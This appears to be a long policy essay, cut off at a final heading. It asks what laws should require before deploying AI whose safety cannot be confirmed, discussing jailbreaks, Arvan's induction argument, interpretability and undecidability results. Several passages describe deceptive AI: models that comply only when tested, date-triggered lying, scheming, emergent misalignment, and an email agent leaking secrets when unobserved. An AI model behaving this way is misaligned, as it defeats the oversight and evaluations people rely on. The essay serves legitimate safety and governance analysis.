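# What to require before AI systems are deployed if their safety cannot be confirmed

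## The claim and the decision it bears on

Public officials who regulate AI repeatedly have to decide whether a company may deploy an advanced model it has built. They would like to know that the model will behave safely, but some philosophers and computer scientists argue that no test or proof, however thorough, can establish this. If this argument is even partly right, a law that requires officials to wait for confirmation will either block every advanced model or let models through on evidence too weak to confirm that they are safe. Legislators then have to decide what else to require.

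Companies still mostly make this decision themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) found that efforts to manage AI risk remained largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write parts of them into law. Companies also do many of the safety assessments of their own products, according to *AI explained*, a guide from UNRIC, a United Nations information office.

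An American official faced this decision in June 2026, after security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, for Anthropic's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. Kahn (2026) reported that the rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, and the company switched both models off for everyone that night. Two weeks later, in a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in daily talks with the company and wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The department lifted its controls on June 30, and Anthropic announced that it would start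 restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government had no trusted, standard process for judging its technical case, even if that case was sound.

This dispute was over the easier kind of evidence. Anyone can demonstrate a jailbreak, because one successful request proves the weakness exists. An official who wants to know that a model will not misbehave of its own accord needs evidence that something is absent, which no single demonstration can provide.

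The property in question is usually called alignment. An AI system is aligned if its behaviour and aims match what people intend, and misaligned otherwise. Bengio and colleagues note that the intentions may be those of developers, users or society as a whole. Verification means establishing that a system has a stated property, whether by proof, by testing or by inspecting its internals. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system meets a set standard. A body can certify a system whose alignment no one has verified if the standard does not require that verification.

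### Where a model's behaviour comes from

Most of the models at issue are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text. Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote, so if a payroll program miscalculates somebody's tax, an engineer can look for the faulty line and fix it. A language model has no such line because it is a network of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength.

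Training sets the network's weights. In the first stage, pre-training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, and the network predicts the next word or fragment of a word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next one and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. This cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has learned a broad range of patterns but has no particular tendency to be helpful or harmless.

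In the next stage, post-training, developers reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not, using people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. They alternate between this and testing until the results meet their specification. Finally, they connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access or a filter that blocks harmful requests. Engineers call the whole assembly a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built around several models.

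Engineers write the training procedure, which produces an enormous list of numbers called weights. To make a model refuse to help with nerve agents, developers reward refusals in a set of examples rather than writing a rule. The weights shift until the model refuses in those examples, and the developers hope that it will also refuse in cases they did not think of. Two sets of weights can give the same answers on every example in training and testing but different answers elsewhere. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, would like to find such differences by examining the weights directly. They can do this for some properties of some models, but Bengio and colleagues still describe the inner workings of these systems as poorly understood.

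### Three claims that sound alike

People who doubt that AI can be shown to be safe may mean any of three things, and they often say all three at once. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article by the philosopher Marcus Arvan, contains the full set: alignment is "a fool's errand", nobody can know which goals a model has learned until it misbehaves, and safety testing creates an illusion of success. Stated separately, the claims are these:

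- The impossibility claim: nobody can make an advanced AI system safe.
- The confirmation claim: an advanced AI system may well be safe, but nobody can establish that it is.
- The testing claim: nobody can establish that an advanced AI system is safe just by observing how it behaves in tests, though other evidence might do it.

Suppose a company wants its model to control the switches of a regional power grid, and the model has passed every test so far. An official who accepts the impossibility claim already has enough reason to refuse. To that official, more testing would be a waste of time, and the law should prohibit deployment, at least for uses where a failure would be grave.

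If the confirmation claim is true, the official will never know whether the model is safe. A statute requiring the company to show safety first would then amount to a ban. Legislators who do not want a ban have to rely on rules that limit the damage if the model turns out to be unsafe, for instance by keeping a human operator able to take back control of the switches.

If only the testing claim is true, the official does not yet know whether the system is safe but may still be able to find out. In that case, the law would change what the company has to hand over. For example, outside examiners might get access to the model's weights and internal activity as well as its test scores.

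Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, give a careful version of the testing claim. Their central point is that a model which hides some property during evaluation leaves the same record as a model which never had it. They restrict this to claims of absence, such as "this model has no hidden objective". For finding out whether a model has some ability, or how biased it is, or how well it holds up under specified conditions, they think tests are often good enough. They would limit in law how much weight behavioural evidence can bear, and they would extend the voluntary access that outside evaluators already get so that it covers three kinds of internal evidence:

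- linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property such as deception from a model's internal activity;
- activation patching, in which researchers replace part of that activity and watch what changes in the output;
- comparisons of the model before and after training.

Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap by itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the safety testing of language models, similarly cautions that findings about a model's internals can suggest new tests but do not certify its overall safety. If that never changes, the testing claim is in practice the same as the confirmation claim. Much therefore depends on how far interpretability research progresses, which no statute can determine.

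### When the law can act

There are four points in a model's life at which a legal rule can apply, and the available evidence differs at each.

Before training there is no model to examine, so a rule at this point has to rely on the developer's plans, such as the amount of computation or the purpose of the project. It also has to define precisely what it covers. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises this problem for proposals to pause "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves how developers build further AI. Such a pause might or might not cover a coding agent that tidies up a training pipeline, or one that runs the experiments and picks the best results. Lorica, who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, doubts that a ban without a clear definition would prohibit anything in particular.

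The next point comes before internal deployment, when the developer's own staff start using the model, perhaps to write code or help build its successor. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know especially little about models at this stage. Lorica thinks a rule requiring developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one is more practical, at least in principle, but he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model had met them.

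External deployment is release to customers or the public, and the official in the opening example makes the decision just before it. Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model's abilities and behaviour before it goes into use, can inform this decision because the model is finished but the public does not have it yet. American policy at this stage is hard to pin down. Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber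 operations. The order also says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised the framework in August without releasing it. In October, Conner still listed the models it covers among the open questions.

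The order also shows how much the meaning of "safe" can vary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks. A model could satisfy every security concern and still be misaligned.

The best evidence of whether an AI system is safe comes from real use after release, but by then the people a mistake could harm are already exposed to it.

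### What the law can require

Most proposals come down to one or more of the following.

- Proof: the developer supplies a mathematical demonstration that the system has a stated safety property under stated conditions.
- A tested threshold: the developer tests the system against a limit fixed in advance, and crossing the limit triggers extra safeguards or stops the project.
- An independent audit: an examiner with no stake in the outcome checks the system, or the company's procedures, against a standard.
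- Monitoring with power to halt: people or software watch the system's actions, outputs or internal activity while it is in use, and somebody has the authority and the means to stop it.
- A safety case: the developer sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and a reviewer accepts or rejects it.
- A licence: nobody may train, use or release the model without official approval.
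- Liability: whoever built or deployed the system pays for the harm it causes.
- A ban: the law forbids a kind of system or a kind of use, either outright or until some condition holds.

A tested threshold can set a limit on either capability or risk. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a weapon, at which extra safeguards are required. A risk threshold is the maximum accepted probability of a stated harm. Measuring an ability is usually much easier than estimating the probability of a disaster, so the choice of threshold greatly affects what testers have to do.

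Several of the requirements mean little until someone defines what satisfies them. If a licence is required, the statute or the regulator still has to say whether a developer gets one by submitting a proof, a test result, a safety case, or just a form and a fee. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warned that licensing would need a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for evaluating models before they reach the market, all of which would take months or years to set up. They also warned that an audit may be a mere formality where standards are malleable and the company being audited pays the auditor.

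It also matters whether a requirement concerns the model or the company. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the law can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Both this and the confirmation claim could be true. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised, restricted access to the weights and reported its incidents, without knowing what the model would do if it controlled a power grid.

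### Three questions for every requirement

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) ask two questions about any proposed AI rule: would compliance do much to reduce the harm at a feasible cost, and is compliance possible? These are good questions for regulation in general, but when we doubt that anyone can confirm safety, we need three more specific ones.

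The effect of a requirement depends on the evidence needed to meet it. The requirement amounts to a ban if nobody can produce that evidence, and it is only a formality if the evidence is easy to produce but has little to do with safety.

A system that hides misbehaviour might pass a safety test because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use. Suppose an honest model always passes a test, and an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular model is hiding something. If a model with something to hide also always passes, the official should still put the chance at 10%, however many tests the model passes. If such a model would fail half the time, one pass lowers the chance to about 5%, and five passes lower it to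 below half a percent. The five-pass figure assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful because a model that recognises one test may well recognise the next.

How much harm could follow before anyone caught the mistake depends on how widely the system is used, what it controls, and how long people take to notice a problem and stop it. Stopping it can be quick if the developer controls the computers it runs on, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both out of service worldwide within hours of the Commerce Department's letter. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Some harms are also over before a halt order could arrive, and a liability rule cannot fully compensate the victims if the loss is larger than the company can pay.

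## The philosophical argument that tests cannot reveal what a model has learned

All three claims above appear in an opinion article by Marcus Arvan, who bases them on a longer paper in AI & Society, *"Interpretability" and "Alignment" Are Fool's Errands* (2025). Arvan calls the paper's argument a proof. It draws on old problems in the philosophy of science rather than on the mathematics of neural networks.

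### From a few tests to an endless list of rules

Users can type anything into a language model, and companies can connect it to anything from a shopping site to a power station. In the January 2025 article for Scientific American, Arvan compares this with chess, where 64 squares allow more lines of play than there are atoms in the universe. Arvan also calls the number of possible prompts "uncountably large". The number is actually finite, but testers will never be able to try more than a tiny fraction of the possibilities. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments that accepts up to a million of them at once has about 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> possible full-length inputs.

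A small sample can be informative if it is chosen at random, which is how pollsters learn a good deal about a country of 300 million people from a thousand of them. But nobody can sample at random from the situations a model will meet in future, and testers cannot stage some of those situations at all. Researchers can have a model run a simulated power grid, but no model has ever had real power over humanity, so no test has covered that case.

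Arvan then compares two rules that a model might have learned, both consistent with such a sample. One is "tell humans the truth". The other is to tell the truth until the first moment of 2026, when the model gains power over humanity, and after that to lie whenever lying helps it reach its goals. Suppose a tester asked the model 10,000 questions during 2025 and got 10,000 truthful answers. Both rules predict all of those answers, so the tester could not use them to work out which rule the model had learned. Seeing no change at the start of 2026 would not settle the matter either, because the date in the second rule could just as well be 2027, 2028 or any later year. For each safe rule that fits the data, infinitely many unsafe ones fit it equally well. Arvan concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect.

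On this view, giving the model a good goal, such as doing what people prefer, does not help, because the model may have learned a warped version of the goal that also fits the data.

The example combines a trigger that testers can fake, the date, with a more difficult one that they may not be able to fake, real power over humanity. A language model has no clock and gets the date from its input or a connected tool, so a tester can tell it that the year is 2031 and see how it responds. Testers cannot give a model real power over humanity as an experiment, so they have to simulate it. If the model can tell a simulated grid from a real one, a lie reserved for the real grid will never show up in the simulation.

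### Emeralds and addition

More than one theory can fit everything anyone has observed, a general problem that philosophers of science call the underdetermination of theory by evidence. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave it a sharper form, the "new riddle of induction". He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are grue, though, those first examined after that date will be blue rather than green. Arvan's rule about lying from 2026 has the same form.

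Arvan's other main source is a puzzle about rule-following that Saul Kripke found in the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies it to language models. In the puzzle, a person who has never added a number as large as 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" this person may always have meant "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person had done before fits both operations. Goodman's riddle concerns which prediction the evidence supports, while Kripke asks what makes it true that the person was adding. Saying that the person was disposed to add does not answer the sceptic, who will ask how anyone knows it was not a disposition to "quadd".

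Something similar happens in real networks. Barman and colleagues found that models which added almost perfectly at the lengths seen in training collapsed on longer numbers. They tried six published remedies. Many helped with longer sums, some considerably, but none eliminated the collapse. Networks can therefore learn a rule that matches the intended one only over a limited range. Still, anyone can discover this failure by testing longer sums, and losing track of digits is very different from planning to deceive later.

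### Why looking inside may not help

Arvan thinks that looking at a model's internals, like testing its behaviour, cannot settle which rule it has learned. Models are too complex for anyone to read a rule off the weights, so researchers watch which parts of the network become active on some set of inputs and then name those parts. Each name is a guess from a limited sample, so a component that researchers label "truthfulness" could equally be "truthfulness until 2027". For this reason Arvan, in Scientific American, rejects Anthropic's claim to have mapped the mind of a model by isolating millions of concepts in it.

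This has some experimental support. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation of how each one worked. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many different sub-networks reproduced the full network's output perfectly, and a single sub-network could have several valid interpretations. Conflicting algorithms also got perfect scores on a standard causal test, in which researchers change an internal value and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

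I would be too quick, however, to treat that as a demonstration of Arvan's point.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so we know exactly what that network will do, whichever account of its internals we prefer. A dispute about how a model works matters to an official only if the rival accounts predict different behaviour in untested cases. Méloux and colleagues themselves raise the option of requiring only that an explanation let researchers predict or control the network. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful. In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that understanding how a whole system is organised would let people anticipate its response to unfamiliar inputs.

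A model also differs from an emerald in that its weights are a finite list of numbers which, together with the input, fix the odds of every possible output. If a model is going to start lying when some event occurs, something in those weights has to respond to signs of the event. Engineers have ruled out hidden exceptions in simpler devices. Nobody could test a processor's division circuit on every pair of numbers, and in 1994 a fault in one led to a recall that cost Intel $475 million. Intel then turned to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets its specification. A proof does not rely on sampling, so Arvan's argument about samples does not apply to it. Whether anyone can produce such a proof for a large neural network is a mathematical question.

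### Equal fit is not equal probability

Arvan's last step, from the number of unsafe rules to their probability, does not follow. Nobody can assign the same positive probability to each of infinitely many rules, because the total would exceed 1. Some rules have to be more probable than others, and the probability that a model has learned an unsafe rule depends on which ones.

Suppose that before any testing an official gives a probability of 1/2 to the rule "always truthful" and spreads the other half over rules of the form "start lying on day *n*", with 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2, 1/16 for day 3 and so on. After ten days of truthful answers, infinitely many of the lying rules still fit the data, but their combined probability has fallen to about one in a thousand. Now suppose the official instead puts that other half on a single rule, "lie on gaining control of a real power grid". Truthful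 answers in tests leave its probability at 1/2, whether the tests last ten days or ten years. How much the tests can reassure the official depends on the probability initially given to triggers that tests cannot reach, not on the number of unsafe rules.

The usual reason for giving unsafe rules little weight is that they are more complex. "Always tell the truth" is shorter than the same rule with an exception, and scientists routinely prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Neural networks seem to have a similar preference, as the title of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) suggests. Their success is also evidence against judging how likely a rule is by counting the rules that fit. Of the functions that fit any collection of labelled photographs, vastly more produce nonsense on new photographs than label them correctly, yet trained networks label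 new photographs well.

But how simple a rule is depends on the language used to state it. In a language whose basic words were "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", defining "green" would require mentioning a date. A network's nearest equivalent to a language is its architecture together with what it learned in pre-training, and researchers do not know in general which rules are short in that language.

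The simplest rule for a model to learn may also be one that nobody wanted. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the researchers added an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security. Perhaps "behave badly" was easier for the network to learn than "write bad code and otherwise behave well", though the researchers leave the cause open.

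Arguments from counting and arguments from simplicity can also lead to different conclusions. In the literature on this problem, a "schemer" is a model that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, separates the claim that a great many possible goals would lead to scheming from the claim that an individual schemer runs on a simpler algorithm than an honest model. The first claim could be true even if every schemer were more complicated than its honest counterpart.

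Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, think training has built-in biases both for and against consistent compliance with a norm. Simplicity favours a model that always complies, since it never has to work out whether anyone would notice a violation. But pre-trained models can often already tell a test from real use, and training may build on that ability to produce a model that complies only when a violation would be noticed. These biases matter only when the two policies earn about the same reward. The researchers imagine an AI agent that handles someone's email and must never pass on private messages, even though leaking one would close a stalled deal. If training rewards closed deals and the scoring software misses the leak, an agent that leaks whenever nobody would notice earns more than one that never leaks. A preference for simple rules may then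 not be enough to prevent leaks. How often such cases arise in training is an empirical question, and developers can partly control how often they do through the tasks they choose.

### Bridges, drugs and systems that can recognise a test

If Arvan's argument defeats confidence in AI systems, it also defeats any other confidence that people draw from experience, including confidence that the police will still be effective tomorrow. A successful drug trial is consistent with the theory that the drug will turn poisonous in 2030, and the fact that a bridge is standing today is consistent with the theory that it will collapse next Tuesday, but nobody closes bridges for that reason. Baum and colleagues make a similar objection to Arvan in a footnote, writing that general scepticism about induction would equally discredit trust in a simple, verified program that only blocks forbidden actions.

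Engineers have a theory of steel, tested in countless other structures, that explains why a bridge should not behave differently on a Tuesday. Nobody has a comparable theory of trained networks. The missing theory cannot be the only reason to trust tests of language models less, because doctors have prescribed many useful drugs without knowing how they worked. But a language model might act differently because it is being tested, which a pill does not do.

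The narrower argument that Baum and colleagues offer in place of Arvan's depends on this difference. Violations that nobody notices leave no trace in the training records, so the records lack the cases in dispute. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". A survey of tax evasion has the same problem if evaders throw the form away, and sending out more forms will not fix it. A disguised test can reveal a problem if the model breaks a rule when it seems to be unobserved, but keeping the rule counts in the model's favour only if it could not tell that it was being tested.

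An official who accepts this argument should stop treating good behaviour in tests as proof of good behaviour elsewhere, but should not conclude from it that the model is dangerous. The argument does not imply that AI models are in fact concealing anything, and the researchers say explicitly that trained models need not be of the conditional kind. It also does not count against bridges or drugs.

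Even a model that is not deceptive may be hard to predict. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, ask how many mistakes a model will make when it answers a request that its developer has restricted. They treat the answer as a series of yes-or-no choices about word fragments and count each departure from the safest answer the model could give as a mistake. For the best possible learner, the worst-case number of mistakes equals Littlestone's dimension, the depth of the largest branching tree of yes-or-no questions in which every path fits one of the safe answers. Theorists had already shown, under a standard assumption, that no fast algorithm can even approximate this number in general. A user who can only send prompts and does not know the safe answers therefore has no efficient way to work out the limit on mistakes beforehand, so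 someone has to generate the answer and read it.

Spelda and Stritecky see an advantage here, because attackers have the same difficulty planning how to make a model misbehave. The researchers call this "safety symmetry", and it breaks down for anyone who knows the safe answers. When they gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash a document containing the preferred answer to a harmless question about computing, they correctly predicted how each reply would begin. A handful of prompts is weak evidence, and a worst-case count of wrong word fragments is very different from the probability of a disaster. For legislators, the useful point is that the result depends on access. An auditor with only a chat window is no better placed than an attacker, and is worse placed if the attacker has tampered with the training data.

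Spelda and Stritecky also connect their result to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who defends induction without trying to prove that the future will resemble the past. Schurz claims that a forecaster who tracks the errors of every available method, and learns from them in the right way, will in the long run do about as well as the best of those methods. This is a good reason to keep learning from a model's record, but doing so offers little protection if the model's first mistake is catastrophic.

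### Policing, deterrence and correction

Arvan concludes in Scientific American that "adequately aligned" behaviour can come only from the methods societies use on people: police, military and social practices that reward good conduct, deter bad conduct and correct offenders. Arvan warns legislators not to believe that safe and interpretable models are within reach, but does not propose a particular law.

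A law that relied on policing alone would require no evidence of safety before deployment. A system that hides misbehaviour would be deployed, and no one could respond until it had committed at least one offence. Societies accept this risk with people partly because one criminal can usually do only limited damage. Copies of an AI model, however, share the same weights, so a fault in one is a fault in all of them. Arvan also expects a misaligned model to hide its aims until it can cause harm, perhaps until it can subvert human control. By then it would be too late for enforcement. These premises better support a rule against ever giving an AI system that much power. A legislator who accepted them would limit in advance what such systems may control, starting with things like the switches of a power grid.

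Baum and colleagues argue that we can trust coworkers we do not observe because we can punish a breach afterwards, whereas a trained model has no lasting interests that punishment could harm. Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, but Baum and colleagues argue that this works like a fine, because it penalizes only the violations that somebody notices and a large enough gain can still outweigh the penalty. They also consider the philosopher David Gauthier's argument that it is rational to keep agreements even when nobody is watching. That argument requires that people can judge one another's character better than chance and can exclude cheats from future cooperation, and Baum and colleagues say that trained models meet neither condition. A blog essay, *Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability* (2025), adds that social disapproval and exclusion work on people partly because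 no individual can overpower society, which a sufficiently capable AI system might be able to do.

Deterrence works better on the companies that build and deploy these systems, because they have money and reputations to lose. Legislators can use liability law to deter them without settling whether a model can fear anything.

Baum and colleagues would rather remove the opportunity for the gravest violations. Their email agent could write freely to recipients its owner had approved, while messages to anyone else would go through a gate, with a person deciding on exceptions. The software that enforces this behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, so its test results are good evidence of how it will behave in use. The approach works best for acts that a programmer can define beforehand, such as opening a file or transferring money. It is weaker where software has to interpret meaning,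 because an agent might still reveal a secret by paraphrasing it in a permitted message. The researchers want such controls to be compulsory because they expect competition to push companies to skimp on them.

### If alignment is not enough

Großmann (2026), who co-wrote that paper, doubts in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even a verified model would be safe to release without further oversight. Großmann first argues that alignment has no fixed target, because people disagree about what they want from AI and change their minds, and AI systems may help to change them. Judging a system by its results does not solve this problem. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. People at the time might reasonably have called it aligned, but if transformers later caused grave harm, people then could call the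 same act misaligned.

Großmann's case against solving alignment rests partly on results in computational complexity and partly on scale. Even a model that fails only once in a million requests will fail a thousand times a day if it handles a billion requests daily. Großmann grants that developers can meet narrow, well-specified aims under restricted conditions, and that many uses do not need perfect behaviour, but rejects a general guarantee for systems in open-ended use.

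Systems that each do as their owners intend can also cause harm together, or through the institutions around them. Großmann cites research on software used to decide where police patrol. More officers in a district record more crime there, which leads the software to send still more officers. This can happen even if every record is accurate. AI agents could similarly swamp a public office with comments or applications that are each lawful. Testing one model on its own would not reveal either problem.

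Großmann therefore treats safety as continuing work. Officials would monitor how AI affects society instead of relying on a one-time certificate, and would periodically reconsider which uses to restrict. Whoever deploys an AI agent would have to remain identifiable and accountable for what it does. Großmann also warns that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay measures that people already need.

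In law, this suggests permissions that expire or come up for review. Such permissions suit harms that build up slowly, such as those from the patrol software, because officials have time to notice them and change course. They help much less with a model that controls a power grid, where the first failure could black out a region before any review.

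## Mathematical limits on proving that an AI system is safe

The strictest possible law would forbid deploying an advanced AI system without a mathematical proof that it is safe. Arvan's argument about samples would not apply to such a proof, and a system could not pass by behaving well only while people watched. But computer scientists have proved several theorems that limit what any checking procedure can achieve. The mathematics is mostly old and well established, but its relevance to legislation depends on the theorems' assumptions, and some recent authors draw broader conclusions than their theorems support.

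### No checker can be right about every program

The central result is Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its code. It states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI. The theorem covers "never produces harmful output" because a program that prints only approved statements has this property and a program that eventually prints something forbidden does not.

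The usual proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no program can answer this for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first to predict whether the second will stop, then does the opposite of what was predicted.

A perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist either. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a simple version of the argument, adapted from earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues, in which the only harmful act is opening a safe:

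1. Choose any program, P, and an input for it.
2. Write a new program, Q, that runs P on that input internally, where P can affect nothing outside, and opens the safe if P stops.
3. Ask the harm-checker whether Q is safe.

Q opens the safe if P stops and never opens it if P runs forever, so a correct result from the checker on Q also shows whether P stops. If the checker were right about every program, we could use it to determine whether each one stops, but no algorithm can do that for all programs.

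Programs that defeat a checker can look ordinary. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has yet proved or refuted. Computers have found no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the program will pass any ordinary test.

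Pérez-Acle also shows that for a rule of the form "never do X", a procedure can eventually confirm every violation by running the program until it breaks the rule, but no procedure can confirm every case of compliance. For other rules, such as "the published report must not depend on a secret" or "the program must eventually answer every request", no procedure can confirm every violation either, partly because an observer cannot tell whether a program has stopped or is just slow.

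Adding rules cannot produce a rulebook that clears every safe program and no unsafe ones. For any rulebook that never clears an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook does not clear, and that is about as long as the rulebook's own checking code. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook. If it finds one, it opens a safe, which is the harmful act in this example. Clearing the program would therefore make it unsafe, so the rulebook never clears it, and the program searches forever without doing any harm.

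### Real computers and neural networks

Turing's argument assumes unlimited memory and time. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program that receives no outside input must eventually stop or repeat itself, and in principle someone could watch until it did. But a computer with only a megabit of memory has about 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states, so this could take far too long to be practical. Even with a time limit, checking can be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always correctly predicts what programs will do within a given number of steps must, for some programs, use roughly that many steps itself. In the worst case, it is no faster than running the program in a sealed test environment for that long.

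One pass through a neural network always ends after a fixed number of calculations, so a checker could in theory try every input. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that there is no general shortcut. For any logical formula with yes-or-no variables, it is possible to build a system that takes values for those variables and behaves safely exactly when they make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if every combination of values makes the formula true, and checking this is a "coNP-complete" problem. A single combination that makes the formula false proves the system unsafe, but every known method of confirming that the system is safe can take an amount of work that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

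Yao also argues that this barrier blocks proof of very low error rates, such as the one failure in a billion that society might demand of a powerful system. The theorem does not support this, because it covers only tolerances smaller than the system's lowest possible nonzero error rate. If a system has 30 yes-or-no inputs and all combinations are equally likely, a single bad combination gives an error rate of about one in 1.07 billion. That is within a tolerance of one in a billion, so the theorem does not apply. Adding inputs lowers the minimum nonzero error rate further. Whether testers can establish such a rate by sampling is a statistical question.

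Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, combines several limits in one theorem. On Agarwal's account, a certifying procedure should have three properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Generality: it certifies every aligned system, and its certificate covers every possible input.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

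Agarwal argues that a verification procedure can have any two of soundness, generality and tractability, but never all three. The best argument, which is enough to establish that no procedure has all three, comes from computational complexity. A procedure that is both sound and general has to be right about every system. For simple networks, the time this takes in the worst case grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size, unless P equals NP, which is an open question. For language models that can reason at unlimited length, it is impossible, because such models can imitate any program and Rice's theorem applies to them.

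Agarwal offers two further barriers, which are less convincing. One concerns networks that give identical outputs on every possible input but differ inside, for instance because somebody has swapped two units along with their connections. Agarwal assumes that one such network may be aligned and the other misaligned, but most of the evidence Agarwal cites is about networks that agree on the training data and differ on other inputs. Two networks that agree on every input will do the same thing in every situation, so an official worried about harm does not need to tell them apart. The assumption also conflicts with another condition of the theorem, that alignment depends only on what a system computes.

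Agarwal's other barrier assumes that a fast procedure can examine only finitely many inputs. This is true of testing, but a procedure that reads the weights can sometimes prove something about infinitely many inputs at once. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network whose last step keeps its output between 0 and 1. That step guarantees, without any testing, that no input can produce an output outside that range.

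*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a more careful theorem about testing alone. The theorem assumes that evaluators see a model's behaviour in only finitely many situations, that models can react to signs that they are being tested, and that two candidate models behave identically in the tested situations but differently elsewhere. No analysis of the test results can then tell the two models apart. This follows almost immediately from the last assumption, and Santos-Grueiro does not present it as a universal impossibility. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one.

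Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour in use. Let *I* be the information, in bits, that a model's inputs carry about whether it is in a test. *I* is 0 if the inputs never help to distinguish tests from use and 1 if they always distinguish them. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and use by at most √(2*I*). If testers reduced *I* to 0.005, the difference could be at most 10 percentage points. This limit is reassuring about frequent misbehaviour but much less so about disasters. A model that does something terrible on one input in a million needs a cue that appears only that often, and such a rare cue adds almost nothing to *I*.

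Santos-Grueiro's evaluators lack information, and a law could give them more by requiring developers to hand over the weights. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has the complete code and unlimited time but still cannot judge every program. Access to a model therefore removes the first obstacle to verification but not the second.

### Systems that change after certification

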